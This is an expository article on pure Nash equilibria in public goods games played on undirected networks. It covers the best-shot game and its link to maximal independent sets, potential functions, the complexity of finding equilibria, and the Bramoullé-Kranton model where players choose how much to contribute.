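# Pure equilibria in public goods games on undirected networks

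## The game, the network and the sets of vertices involved

A public goods game on a network is a game theory model in which each player decides whether, or how much, to contribute to something that the player's neighbours can also use. A neighbour is anyone linked to the player, such as a friend, a colleague or the next town. Economists call something shared in this way a local public good, because its benefits go no further than the neighbours. In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) described such goods as non-excludable along social or geographic links, meaning that contributors cannot stop their neighbours from using them. They found that every social network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and the others free ride, providing nothing and using what their neighbours provide.

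*Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) gives the example of a book that friends can lend to each other. Access to the book is worth 1 to each person, and a copy costs c, where 0 < c < 1. A person who buys the book gets 1 − c. A person who does not buy it but has a friend who did gets 1. If neither the person nor any friend buys it, the person gets 0. Everyone would therefore rather borrow than buy, and rather buy than go without. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2010) suggests that the same incentives can arise among nearby towns that could share a library or a fire brigade.

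In the basic versions of the game, the buyers in a stable outcome form a maximal independent set, and every finite network has at least one such set. This depends on links running both ways. With one-way links, a stable outcome without randomisation may not exist, as *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (2024) notes.

### Players, links and best responses

The network is a finite graph with n vertices, one for each player, and links between some pairs of vertices. It is undirected, so if Ann is a neighbour of Ben, Ben is a neighbour of Ann, and either can borrow from the other. No vertex has a link to itself. A player's payoff depends only on the player's own choice and the neighbours' choices. Players further away still matter indirectly, because a neighbour's choice depends on the choices of that neighbour's other neighbours, and so on.

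A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the book example, the best response is to buy if no friend buys and not to buy if at least one does. A pure equilibrium is a choice for every player, without randomising, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Let uᵢ be player i's payoff, xᵢ be i's choice and x₋ᵢ be everyone else's choices. Then x is a pure equilibrium if uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative yᵢ open to that player. Because the condition only covers deviations by one player at a time, x can be a pure equilibrium even if two friends could both do better by switching together.

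The choices in the book example are strategic substitutes, meaning that the more a player's neighbours contribute, the less that player wants to contribute. Jackson and Zenou define this as the condition that a player's gain in payoff from moving to a higher choice does not grow when others move to higher choices. The condition holds here because buying the book brings a gain of 1 − c when no friend has it and a loss of c when a friend does.

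The opposite case is strategic complements, where a player wants to do more when the neighbours do more. Choosing the same software as one's colleagues is a typical example. These games have a pure equilibrium under mild conditions, and a simple procedure finds one when each player has finitely many choices. All players start at their highest choice, and in each round they all move at once to their highest best response. Choices never go up from one round to the next, so the process must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium.

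With substitutes, this procedure can run forever. If two friends both buy the book, each would have done better to borrow, so neither buys the next time. Then neither has access, so both buy again. There are pure equilibria in which one friend buys and the other borrows, but simultaneous best responses never reach them from this starting point. Jackson and Zenou point out that the general existence result for complements does not carry over to substitutes.

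### Why existence needs an argument

Some finite games have no pure equilibrium. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each put down a coin showing heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins show the same side, and the other player wins if they differ. If both coins show heads, the other player gains by switching to tails. The matcher then gains by switching to tails too, after which the other player gains by returning to heads, and then so does the matcher. This cycle passes through all four possible outcomes, and in each of them one player gains by switching.

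If players may randomise, an equilibrium does exist, in which each tosses a fair coin. By standard theorems, every finite game has such a mixed equilibrium. For a public good, though, a mixed equilibrium can be an unattractive prediction. The book example with two friends has one in which each buys with probability 1 − c. If the book costs half of what it is worth to them, then nobody buys it a quarter of the time, and both do another quarter of the time. In a pure equilibrium exactly one friend buys, so neither kind of waste occurs.

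In matching pennies, one player wants to copy and the other wants to differ. The friends deciding about a book both want to differ, which gives their game a structure that matching pennies lacks. Jackson and Zenou stress that a game without some specific structure of this sort may have no pure equilibrium, so an existence proof has to identify the structure and show that it is sufficient. Many such proofs use one of two methods. The first is to find a function that increases whenever a player changes their action to improve their payoff, and the second is to construct the set of contributors directly.

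### Potential functions

A potential function is a single function of all players' choices that rises whenever any player makes an improving move, that is, changes their own choice and gains by it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the concept in a 1996 paper. In its strictest form, the exact potential, the function changes by precisely the same amount as the payoff of the player who moves. If x and x′ differ only in player i's choice, then

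φ(x′) − φ(x) = uᵢ(x′) − uᵢ(x).

The existence of a pure equilibrium needs less than this. It is enough that φ goes up whenever the mover gains, by whatever amount.

A finite game has finitely many combinations of choices, so φ reaches its maximum at one of them. If a player could gain by deviating from that combination, φ would rise above its maximum, which is impossible, so the combination is a pure equilibrium. Players can also reach a pure equilibrium from any starting combination by making improving moves one at a time. Since φ rises with every move, no combination repeats, and the process must end at a combination where no player has an improving move. Some authors choose the opposite sign, so that the function falls with each improving move and the proof uses its minimum instead.

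The example of two friends and one book illustrates this. Let φ be 0 if nobody buys, 1 − c if one friend buys and 1 − 2c if both do. Buying changes a friend's payoff by 1 − c if the other has not bought and by −c if the other has. In each case φ changes by the same amount, so it is an exact potential. It is largest when exactly one friend buys, and both such outcomes are pure equilibria. However, φ is not the friends' total payoff. With one buyer, the total is 2 − c and φ is 1 − c. A potential reflects individual incentives, so its maximum need not be the best outcome for the group.

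Matching pennies has no potential, because its improving moves form a cycle through all four outcomes. A potential φ would have to increase with every move and still return to its starting value.

Games in which players choose an amount can also have a potential. For smooth payoffs, Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, apply a test due to Monderer and Shapley to network games. A small increase in player j's amount changes the extra payoff that player i gets from giving a little more. An exact potential exists when, for every pair of players and at all amounts, this effect equals the effect of i's amount on j's extra payoff. With quadratic payoffs and links that have the same strength in both directions, the two effects are equal, so an exact potential exists. It remains a potential when players' choices are restricted, so a function found for amounts still works if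 players must pick between zero and one fixed amount. If the possible amounts form a continuum, the potential must also reach a maximum, which is guaranteed in the finite case.

### Independent, dominating and maximal independent sets

The direct method uses three terms from graph theory. An independent set is a set of vertices with no links between them. A set of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside it is linked to at least one vertex in it. (Jackson and Zenou also require the members of a dominating set to be connected to each other through the set, but the standard definition does not.) An independent set is maximal if adding any other vertex would create a link inside it.

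A maximal independent set need not be the largest one. In a star, where one central vertex is linked to each of several leaves, the centre alone is a maximal independent set because every leaf is its neighbour. The leaves together form another, which can be far bigger.

Sets of this kind go back to 1862, when de Jaenisch asked how few queens can stand on a chessboard so that none attacks another and together they attack every empty square. If squares are vertices, and two squares share a link when a queen could move between them on an empty board, the queens must occupy an independent dominating set. On an ordinary board, the smallest such arrangement has five queens and the largest has eight.

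An independent set is maximal exactly when it is dominating. Let S be an independent set.

- Suppose S is dominating. Every vertex outside S then has a neighbour in S, so adding any of them would put a link inside the set. Hence S is maximal.
- Suppose S is not dominating. Then some vertex outside S has no neighbour in S. Adding that vertex gives a larger independent set, so S is not maximal.

A maximal independent set is therefore the same as an independent dominating set. In the book example, independence means that no buyer has a friend who also bought, and domination means that everyone who did not buy has a friend to borrow from.

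Every finite graph has a maximal independent set, and a greedy procedure finds one. Each round adds to the set any vertex that is neither in it nor ruled out, then rules out that vertex's neighbours. The procedure stops when no vertices remain. No two members share a link, since choosing the first would have ruled out the second. Every vertex outside the set was ruled out by some member, so it has a neighbour in the set. The set is therefore independent and dominating, and the procedure takes at most n rounds.

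The resulting set depends on the order of the picks, and the number of possible sets can be large. Dall'Asta and colleagues generated a random network of 20 vertices with four links each and counted 128 maximal independent sets. Two had four members, one had eight, and most had six or seven. Other networks from the same random process gave completely different counts. A graph with n vertices can have up to about 3 to the power n/3 such sets. A graph made of separate triangles reaches that bound, because any one of the three vertices can be picked in each triangle.

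Finding one maximal independent set is thus easy, but finding one with a particular property may be hard. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers a computer can check fast. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if it is itself a yes-or-no question of that kind. Finding a maximal independent set with as few members as possible is NP-hard, as Dall'Asta and colleagues note, and deciding whether a graph has one with at most k members is NP-complete.

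### Three small graphs

Three graphs are small enough to work out by hand and different enough to show how the versions of the game differ. The path has four vertices in a row, a-b-c-d. The star has a centre linked to four leaves, which have no other links. The double star has two linked hubs, I and J, each with three leaves of its own.

| Graph | Maximal independent sets | Number of members |
|---|---|---|
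| Path a-b-c-d | {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,d} | 2 in each |
| Star with four leaves | the centre; the four leaves | 1; 4 |
| Double star | all six leaves; I with J's three leaves; J with I's three leaves | 6; 4; 4 |

These lists are complete. On the path, a's only neighbour is b, so a set that dominates a must contain a or b, and an independent set cannot contain both. By the same argument, the set must contain exactly one of c and d. That leaves four combinations, of which {b,c} is not independent because b and c are linked.

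If the centre of the star is in the set, no leaf can be. Otherwise every leaf must be, since a leaf has no other neighbour that could cover it. The same holds for each hub of the double star and its own leaves. The link between the hubs only prevents both from being in the set, so three sets are possible.

Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006), in *Network Games*, studied the same pattern of two stars, with five leaves per hub. While the stars are separate, the two hubs form a maximal independent set, so two contributors are enough for all twelve people. Once the hubs are linked, the smallest maximal independent set has six members. With payoffs like those in the book example, the group's total falls from 12 − 2c to 12 − 6c at best. Linking one hub to a leaf of the other star does not cause this loss, because the hubs are still not linked to each other and still cover everyone else.

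## The best-shot game: one contributor nearby is enough

Friends deciding who should buy a book are playing what economists call the best-shot game. A player who contributes gets 1 − c, where 0 < c < 1. A free rider gets 1 if at least one neighbour contributes and 0 otherwise, so a second contributing neighbour adds nothing. The game doesn't cover cases where players choose how much to give, need more than one contributor, or can share with only some of their neighbours.

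The best-shot game gets its name from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, as Dall'Asta and colleagues note. In 1983 Hirshleifer compared several rules for turning individual efforts into a public good. Under the usual rule, the community gets the sum of what its members provide. Under the weakest-link rule, it gets the smallest individual amount, as when each member is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when any one member's success secures a prize for everyone. Hirshleifer's game had no network, which is equivalent to linking every player to every other. Galeotti and colleagues studied the game on networks, where the one contribution each player needs must be their own or a neighbour's.

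The exact payoffs matter little, because any good worth more than it costs leads to the same rule, which is to contribute if no neighbour does and otherwise free ride. *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game* (Boncinelli and Pin, 2010) defines the game by these best responses alone. Costs can also differ between players, as in some of the games in *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2021). Players whose costs exceed 1 never contribute. The others then play a best-shot game among themselves, which still has a pure equilibrium, but a player with a high cost may go without the good.

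### Why the contributors form a maximal independent set

In the best-shot game, a set of players can be the contributors in a pure equilibrium if and only if it is a maximal independent set.

Let S be the set of contributors in a pure equilibrium. If two members of S were neighbours, either could stop contributing, use the other's contribution and raise their payoff from 1 − c to 1. So S is independent. If a player outside S had no neighbour in S, that player would get 0 and could get 1 − c by contributing. So S is also dominating, and therefore a maximal independent set.

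Let S be any maximal independent set, and let exactly its members contribute. A member of S has no contributing neighbour, so stopping would lower that member's payoff from 1 − c to 0. A player outside S has a neighbour in S, so contributing would lower that player's payoff from 1 to 1 − c. Every deviation strictly lowers the deviating player's payoff, so this is a strict pure equilibrium.

Since every finite network has a maximal independent set, every best-shot game on a finite undirected network has a pure equilibrium. The path has three pure equilibria, the star has two and the double star has three.

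The best-shot game can also have mixed equilibria, as in the example of the two friends. Darvariu and colleagues mistakenly state that it has none. Bramoullé and Kranton point out that many games in which players choose an amount do have no mixed equilibria.

### Revising one at a time

Players can reach a pure equilibrium without knowing the whole network. If they revise their choices one at a time, and only when doing so raises their own payoff, no player revises more than twice.

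A decision to start contributing is final. Suppose Ann starts, which she does only if none of her neighbours is contributing. From then on every neighbour can use her contribution, so none of them has a reason to start. Ann therefore never gets a contributing neighbour and never has a reason to stop. This means a player who begins as a free rider moves at most once, and a player who begins as a contributor moves at most twice, by stopping and later starting again. With n players there are at most 2n moves, and the process can only end at a pure equilibrium. Komarovsky, Levit and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient equilibria in a public goods game*, likewise found that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of players.

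The argument depends on links running both ways. If Ann could use Ben's contribution but Ben could not use hers, Ben might start contributing after she does and give her a reason to stop.

On the path a-b-c-d, let everyone contribute at first, and let the players take turns in alphabetical order:

| Turn | Situation | Choice | Contributors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b contributes | stops | b, c, d |
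| b | c contributes | stops | c, d |
| c | d contributes | stops | d |
| d | c does not contribute | continues | d |
| a | b does not contribute | starts again | a, d |

Nobody wants to move after that, and only a has moved twice. If instead a stops and then c does, the process ends at {b,d}. If d stops and then b does, it ends at {a,c}. All three equilibria can therefore be reached from the same starting point.

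Players can cycle forever, as the two friends did, but this requires them all to keep responding at the same moment. In Boncinelli and Pin's model, each player responds to the previous round with a fixed probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise makes no change. From any combination of choices, there is some chance that redundant contributors stop one by one until no two contributors are neighbours, and that players without access then start one by one until everyone has it. This chance recurs until the process settles, so the process reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1.

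A potential function gives another proof of existence. Komarovsky and colleagues showed that the best-shot game has one, and a simple choice is

φ = (number of contributors) − 2 × (number of links between contributors).

Let φ be the number of contributors minus twice the number of links between contributors. A player who starts contributing when no neighbour contributes raises φ by 1. A player who stops when k ≥ 1 neighbours contribute removes one contributor and k links, which raises φ by 2k − 1. So φ rises with every improving move, though it is not an exact potential.

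The function φ is closely related to the potential for quadratic payoffs. Bramoullé and Kranton observe that a best-shot player acts like someone who subtracts the neighbours' total contribution from a target and picks 0 or 1, whichever is closer to the result. Any target strictly between ½ and 3/2 works. With a target of 1, the quadratic potential restricted to these two choices is half of φ.

The maximum of φ is a poor guide to efficiency because it occurs at the largest independent sets, which are the equilibria with the most contributors. On the star, φ is 4 when the leaves contribute and only 1 when the centre does, although the centre alone could provide the good to everyone with one contribution instead of four.

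### Serving everyone without being an equilibrium

In every pure equilibrium, the contributors form a dominating set, but not every dominating set is an equilibrium. In the double star, all eight players benefit if the hubs I and J contribute. The total payoff is then 8 − 2c, the highest possible, since no single player is linked to all the others. But I and J are neighbours, so each would do better to stop contributing and use the other's contribution.

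If I stops contributing, it saves the cost c, but its three leaves lose access and each has to contribute. The new equilibrium has four contributors, J and I's leaves, and a total payoff of 8 − 4c. This is the highest total payoff of any equilibrium. The equilibrium in which all six leaves contribute gives only 8 − 6c. With k leaves on each hub, two contributors could still serve everyone, but every equilibrium would have at least k + 1. The smallest number of contributors in an equilibrium can therefore be arbitrarily many times the size of a smallest dominating set. In the path and the star, the two numbers are equal because some equilibrium is also a smallest dominating set.

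Komarovsky and colleagues showed, however, that every pure equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose an equilibrium has contributors S, and some alternative leaves nobody worse off. Free riders already get 1, the highest possible payoff, so they must still free ride in the alternative, and its contributors must all come from S. If a member of S stopped contributing, they would need a contributing neighbour to avoid falling to 0. That neighbour would also have to be in S, but no two members of S are linked. So everyone in S must keep contributing, and the alternative is the original equilibrium. In the double star, switching the contributors from J and I's leaves to the two hubs would raise each of the three leaves' payoffs by c, but lower I's by c.

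### The number and size of equilibria

A network of n players has at most about 3^(n/3) pure equilibria, which is also the maximum number of maximal independent sets it can have. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2009) collects results showing that the limit falls to 2^(n/2) if the network contains no triangles. A network of separate pairs of friends reaches this lower limit, because either friend in each pair can be the contributor. For 20 players, the limits are about 1,500 and 1,024. These are small fractions of the roughly one million possible combinations of choices, but they still leave many outcomes for anyone trying to predict what will happen. A star, by contrast, has only two equilibria, however many leaves it has.

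Counts for three 20-player networks show how much the number of contributors can vary. In the first two, every player has four links. The first is the network with 128 equilibria from Dall'Asta and colleagues, and the second is from Boncinelli and Pin. The third, also from Dall'Asta and colleagues, is a scale-free network, where players average four links but a few have many more.

| Contributors | Four links each, first network | Four links each, second network | Scale-free network |
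|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 17 | 2 |
| 6 | 58 | 81 | 6 |
| 7 | 42 | 32 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 to 12 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| All equilibria | 128 | 132 | 48 |

The scale-free network has fewer equilibria, but the number of contributors ranges from four in the best to 12 in the worst. The best-connected players don't always contribute in the best equilibria, even though each can serve many others. In one of the two equilibria with four contributors, a player with ten links free rides, while two of the contributors have only three links each.

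Dall'Asta and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to estimate what share of players can contribute in equilibrium on large random networks. When each player has four links, the share ranges from about 22% to 42%. Greedy procedures quickly find equilibria of typical size, somewhere in the middle of this range, but equilibria near either end are hard to find.

Assuming that players know less also narrows the predictions. Galeotti and colleagues consider players who know how many neighbours they will have but not who those neighbours will be. A player with many neighbours can be fairly confident that at least one will contribute. In their example of a large random network, the only equilibrium in which players with the same number of links behave alike has a cutoff. Players with fewer links than the cutoff contribute, those with more free ride, and those at the cutoff may randomise.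 Once the network becomes known, however, this outcome may no longer be an equilibrium, because two players with few links can turn out to be neighbours who have both contributed.

### Why the cheapest equilibrium is hard to find

The greedy procedure does not control the number of contributors. Finding an equilibrium with the most contributors is the NP-hard problem of finding a largest independent set, since such a set is always maximal and therefore an equilibrium.

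Finding the fewest contributors is also NP-hard, and a puzzle from logic shows why. Take a list of clauses such as "p or not-q or r", and ask whether the variables can take values, true or false, that make every clause true. This is the satisfiability problem, the best-known NP-complete problem. Any such list can be turned into a network:

- For each variable p, add three players who are all linked to each other: one for p, one for not-p, and a spare player with no other links.
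- For each clause, add one player and link them to the players for the terms in that clause.

With v variables, every equilibrium has at least v contributors, because each spare player needs a contributor in their own triangle. An equilibrium with exactly v contributors has one in each triangle and none among the clause players. Each clause player must then have a contributing neighbour, who represents a term in that clause, so setting all the contributing terms to true makes every clause true. If the spare player contributes, the variable can take either value. Conversely, if some assignment makes every clause true, the players for its true terms form an equilibrium with v contributors, because no two of them are linked and every other player is linked to at least one of them. So an equilibrium with v contributors exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a fast method for finding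 the equilibrium with the fewest contributors would give a fast method for solving every such puzzle.

Unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems, no fast method can guarantee, on every network, an equilibrium whose number of contributors is within a fixed multiple of the minimum. To show this, we can replace each clause player with a thousand copies who are not linked to one another. If the puzzle has a solution, v contributors are still enough. If it has no solution, every equilibrium leaves at least one clause without a contributing term, and all thousand copies of that clause's player must contribute. Adding more copies widens the gap. On trees, which are connected networks without cycles, a fast method does find an equilibrium with the fewest contributors. The path, the star and the double star are all trees.

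### Reaching a cheap equilibrium

Players left to themselves often reach an equilibrium with more contributors than necessary. Suppose everyone on the star contributes at first, and at each step one randomly chosen player among those who want to change does so. The centre ends up as the only contributor if all four leaves stop before it does, which happens one time in five. Otherwise the centre stops while at least one leaf is still contributing, and all four leaves end up contributing. *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (2014) finds the same tendency on random networks, where players with many links are more likely to free ride because they are more likely to have a contributing neighbour.

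Mistakes can make this worse. *Stochastic stability in best shot network games* (Boncinelli and Pin, 2012) analyzes a model in which players usually give their best response but occasionally err. If the only possible error is that a contributor stops, only the equilibria with the most contributors remain common in the long run as errors become very rare. Car sharing is an example, since a driver's car can break down but a passenger cannot accidentally acquire one.

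The proof compares how many errors it takes to move between equilibria. A contributor in equilibrium never stops voluntarily, because no neighbour starts while that contributor is active. To get from an equilibrium S to another equilibrium S′, every contributor who is in S but not in S′ must therefore fail. If S has more contributors than S′, moving from S to S′ takes more failures than moving back. On the star, the leaves can start contributing after one failure by the centre, but all four leaves must fail before the centre contributes again. If each failure has a probability of 1%, four at once have a probability of one in a hundred million. The result depends on who errs. Boncinelli and Pin also show that every equilibrium survives if free riders contribute by mistake at least as often as contributors stop by mistake.

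A planner could instead use deliberate disturbances to move players towards equilibria with fewer contributors. Dall'Asta and colleagues propose a mechanism for a planner who sees only who contributes, not the network. Starting from an equilibrium, the planner picks a free rider at random and pays them to contribute. The chosen player's contributing neighbours then stop, and some of those neighbours' other neighbours may have to start. The changes reach at most two links from the chosen player and end in a new equilibrium. If it has fewer contributors, the planner keeps it. If it has d ≥ 0 more, the planner keeps it with probability t^(−εd), where t is the current step number and ε is a positive constant, and otherwise reverses the payments.

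Accepting some worse outcomes prevents the process from getting stuck. The planner can reach any equilibrium from any other by inducing the contributors of the desired equilibrium to start one after another, since each of them then has no reason to stop. In the limit of infinite time, the mechanism ends with probability 1 at an equilibrium with the fewest contributors, provided that ε is below 1/(nd), where n is the number of equilibria and d is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers of contributors in them. For the network with 128 equilibria, this bound is 1/512. With ε that small, the planner would accept an extra contributor more than 97% of the time even after a million steps.

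The process runs faster with larger values of ε but loses the guarantee. In simulations on networks of 20 players, Dall'Asta and colleagues set ε as high as a thousand times the bound. On networks where everyone had four links, at least half the runs still found an equilibrium with the fewest contributors. Results were worse on scale-free networks because the process could get stuck at equilibria with many more contributors than necessary.

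Payments between players can also support outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game. In the double star, suppose each leaf offers its hub slightly more than c/3 on condition that the hub contributes. Both hubs then prefer to contribute, and each leaf pays far less than c. If one leaf withdrew its offer, its hub would stop contributing and the leaf would have to pay the full cost itself. Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues (2018) prove in *Incentive-based search for efficient equilibria of the public goods game* that transfers can stabilise an outcome with the highest total payoff. In a version where players benefit further when several neighbours contribute, their procedure turns any initial outcome into a stable one that is at least as efficient, whereas in their experiments best responses alone led to stable outcomes less efficient than the starting point.

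A planner who knows the network and can assign roles can search for a good equilibrium. Darvariu and colleagues build an independent set one player at a time, choosing each addition by tree search, which tries out many possible continuations. Every completed set is an equilibrium, so the search can aim for low cost or for equal payoffs. They tested games with 15 to 100 players. On small networks, the search matched the best equilibrium in most settings, and on larger ones it outperformed earlier methods, especially when costs differed between players. With unequal costs, the equilibrium with the fewest contributors may not have the lowest total cost. If contributing costs the centre of the star 0.9 and each of the four leaves 0.1, the total cost is 0.9 when the centre contributes and 0.4 when the leaves do. A neural network trained to imitate the search achieved 99.5% of its performance and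 ran about a thousand times faster on the largest networks.

Some physical systems are suited to finding the equilibria with the most contributors. Di Gregorio, Ferrannini and Fissore (2025), in *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems*, simulated a quantum computer made of neutral atoms, in which an excited atom prevents nearby atoms from becoming excited. If excited atoms represent contributors, the lowest-energy state is a largest independent set. They ran the simulation 1,000 times on each of two small graphs. One graph had five equilibria, one of which was largest, and the other had four equilibria of equal size. The most frequent results were mostly the largest sets. The method applies directly only to networks that can be drawn on a plane so that two players are linked exactly when they are within a fixed distance of each other, which rules out even a star with six leaves.

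## Choosing how much to give: the Bramoullé-Kranton model

In the model that Bramoullé and Kranton published in 2007, players can contribute any amount from zero upwards, whereas players in the best-shot game only choose whether to contribute. Their main example is innovation. A farmer might decide how many plots to plant with a new kind of seed, and then learn from the neighbours' plots as well as their own.

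Let xᵢ be the amount that player i gives and sᵢ the total that i's neighbours give. Player i's payoff is

uᵢ = b(xᵢ + sᵢ) − cxᵢ,

where c > 0 is the cost of each unit and b is the benefit from all the units within reach. Nothing within reach means no benefit, so b(0) = 0. Every extra unit raises the benefit, but by less than the one before. In symbols, b′ > 0 and b″ < 0, which makes b strictly concave. A neighbour's unit is worth exactly as much as one's own, though other versions of the model discount it.

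### The target amount and the best response

The first bit of the good is worth more than it costs, so b′(0) > c, and the marginal benefit b′ eventually drops below c. Since b′ falls steadily, it equals c at exactly one amount, the target e*, which a player with no neighbours would give.

For a player with neighbours, giving slightly more changes the payoff at the rate b′(xᵢ + sᵢ) − c. This rate is positive as long as the total within reach is below e*, and negative once the total is above e*. The player therefore tops up whatever the neighbours give until the total reaches e*, and gives nothing if it is already there:

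best response = max(0, e* − sᵢ).

For example, if b(x) = 2 ln(1 + x) and c = 1, then b′(x) = 2/(1 + x), which equals c at x = 1, so e* = 1. A player whose neighbours give 0.3 in total gives 0.7, and one whose neighbours give 1.5 in total gives nothing.

In a pure equilibrium, the amounts given by a player and their neighbours add up to at least e*, and to exactly e* if the player gives anything. Kundu and Pandey (2021) prove this by contradiction in *Multiple Public Goods in Networks*. A player whose total is below e* would gain by giving more, and a contributor whose total is above e* would gain by giving less. Conversely, any combination of amounts that meets both conditions is an equilibrium, because everyone is then playing the best response above.

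Every equilibrium in this model is pure. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give 0 or 1. Giving ½ for certain has the same expected cost but a higher expected benefit, because b is strictly concave. This is true whatever the neighbours do, even if they randomise too. More generally, a player who randomises would always do better to give their expected contribution for certain. This argument doesn't work in the best-shot game, where players can't give fractional amounts.

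### Two proofs that an equilibrium exists

One proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Here the set consists of all combinations in which each player gives between 0 and e*. This set is a square for two players and a cube for three. The function takes each combination to the players' best responses to it. Players may give more than e*, but their best responses never exceed it, so the result is still in the set. The function is continuous because small changes in the amounts given lead to only small changes in the best responses. By Brouwer's theorem, some combination is its own best response, so it is a pure equilibrium.

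With two linked players and e* = 1, the best-response function takes (x, y) to (1 − y, 1 − x). Every point with x + y = 1 is fixed, including (½,½). The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but players may not reach one, because simultaneous best responses can still cycle between (0,0) and (1,1).

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, argue that an equilibrium exists because the sets of choices are compact (closed and bounded) and payoffs are continuous. These two properties alone guarantee only an equilibrium that may involve randomising, but a pure one exists because b is also concave. Bramoullé and Kranton note in their 2015 survey that the fixed-point argument also works when links run only one way.

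The other proof directly constructs a specialized equilibrium, in which everyone gives either e* or nothing, and it depends on links being two-way. If each member of a set S gives e* and everyone else gives nothing, the result is an equilibrium exactly when S is a maximal independent set, as in the best-shot game. When S is such a set, each member's neighbours give nothing, so the member wants to give e*, and each outsider has at least one neighbour giving e*, so the outsider wants to give nothing. Otherwise, either two members are linked and each would rather give nothing, since the other gives e*, or some outsider has no neighbour who gives and would rather give e*.

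Since the greedy procedure finds a maximal independent set in any finite network, it also finds a specialized equilibrium. The specialized equilibria have the same contributors as the pure equilibria of the best-shot game, so there are equally many of them, and finding one with the fewest contributors is just as hard. The free riders' payoffs differ, because a second contributing neighbour raises a free rider's benefit from b(e*) to b(2e*) here but adds nothing in the best-shot game.

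The construction requires players who can give e* on their own. Allouch and King (2019), in *Constrained public goods in networks*, cap what each player can give, which may make full specialization impossible.

### Equilibria in which contributors share the effort

Brouwer's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists but not what kind it is, and many equilibria are not specialized. In a distributed equilibrium, everyone gives something, but less than e*. Equilibria that are neither specialized nor distributed are called hybrid.

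If every player is linked to every other, they all benefit from the same total contribution. In equilibrium this total must be exactly e*, and any split of it among the players is an equilibrium. The lecture slides *Play on networks 1* (2005) give three examples for four players and e* = 1. Each can give ¼, or one can give everything, or two can give ¼ and ¾ while the others free ride. On a circle of four players, each can give ⅓, since everyone then has their own third and two more from their neighbours. If every player in a network has k links, there is always a distributed equilibrium in which each gives e*/(k + 1).

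A connected network with more than two players has no distributed equilibrium if any player has only one link. Suppose Ann's only neighbour is Ben, and both contribute. For Ann, the equilibrium condition is that her amount and Ben's add up to e*. For Ben, those two amounts plus whatever his other neighbours give must also add up to e*, so his other neighbours must give nothing.

The same argument applies to any forest, which is a network without cycles. The links between contributors divide them into connected groups. Each group has no cycles, so if it has more than one player, some member has only one link inside it. By Ann and Ben's argument, that player and their neighbour make up the whole group. So each contributor in a forest either gives e* alone or splits e* with one linked partner.

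| Network | All equilibria when e* = 1 |
|---|---|
| Path a-b-c-d | (t, 1 − t, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1 − t, t), for every t from 0 to 1 |
| Star with four leaves | the centre gives 1; or each leaf gives 1 |
| Double star | all six leaves give 1 each; or one hub and the other hub's leaves do |
| Circle of four | each gives ⅓; or two opposite players give 1 each |
| Everyone linked to everyone | every split of 1 |

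On the path, a and b can share because c gets 1 from d and doesn't need b's contribution. At t = 0 the contributors are b and d, and at t = 1 they are a and d. From there, c can gradually take over from d until only a and c contribute. The three specialized equilibria are the two ends and the midpoint of one continuous chain of equilibria. The middle players b and c can't share, because a would get less than 1 from b and would start to contribute.

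On the star, if the centre split the effort with one leaf, the other leaves would have too little and would contribute as well. The same applies to the hubs of the double star. Bramoullé and Kranton showed in their 2007 paper that in many networks, including these two, the only possible outcome is for some players to give the full amount and the rest nothing.

Where several kinds of equilibrium exist, we have some reason to expect the specialized ones. Only these can survive small disturbances, and Huang and colleagues cite 2012 laboratory experiments by Rosenkranz and Weitzel in which specialized equilibria arose more naturally than the others.

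Under specialization, some players do all the contributing, which may seem unfair to them. Kundu and Pandey point to experiments in which people punish free riders or withdraw their own contributions, and ask whether the burden can be spread when a network needs several goods. If the benefit of each good doesn't depend on the others, players decide about each one separately, so each good can have its own maximal independent set of contributors. With two goods, the centre of the star could provide one and the leaves the other. On the double star, I and the leaves of J could provide one good, and J and the leaves of I the other. On the path, a and c could provide one, and b and d the other. In each case, everyone contributes to exactly one good. With three goods, someone on the path must provide more than one, because each good needs two full contributors and there are only four players.

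### Players with different targets

So far every player has had the same target, but a player with lower costs or a greater need for the good would have a higher one. Bramoullé and Kranton's survey gives each player their own benefit function and cost, so player i has a personal target eᵢ*, and the best response is max(0, eᵢ* − sᵢ). Brouwer's theorem still applies, with the highest target as the upper limit on what anyone gives.

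A specialized equilibrium still exists, but the order in which the greedy procedure takes the players now matters. It goes from the highest target to the lowest, breaking ties in any way. Each player gives their whole target if no neighbour is contributing yet, and nothing otherwise. No two contributors are linked, so each of them gets nothing from neighbours and wants to give the full target. Each free rider has a contributing neighbour who came earlier in the order. That neighbour's target is at least as high as the free rider's own, so this one contribution is enough for the free rider to want to give nothing.

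The procedure can fail to produce an equilibrium if it uses any other order. Suppose the centre of the star has a target of 1 and each leaf has a target of 2. The centre alone is a maximal independent set, but if only the centre contributed, each leaf would have 1 and want another 1. Once the leaves contributed that, the centre would stop contributing. In the only equilibrium, each leaf gives 2 and the centre gives nothing.

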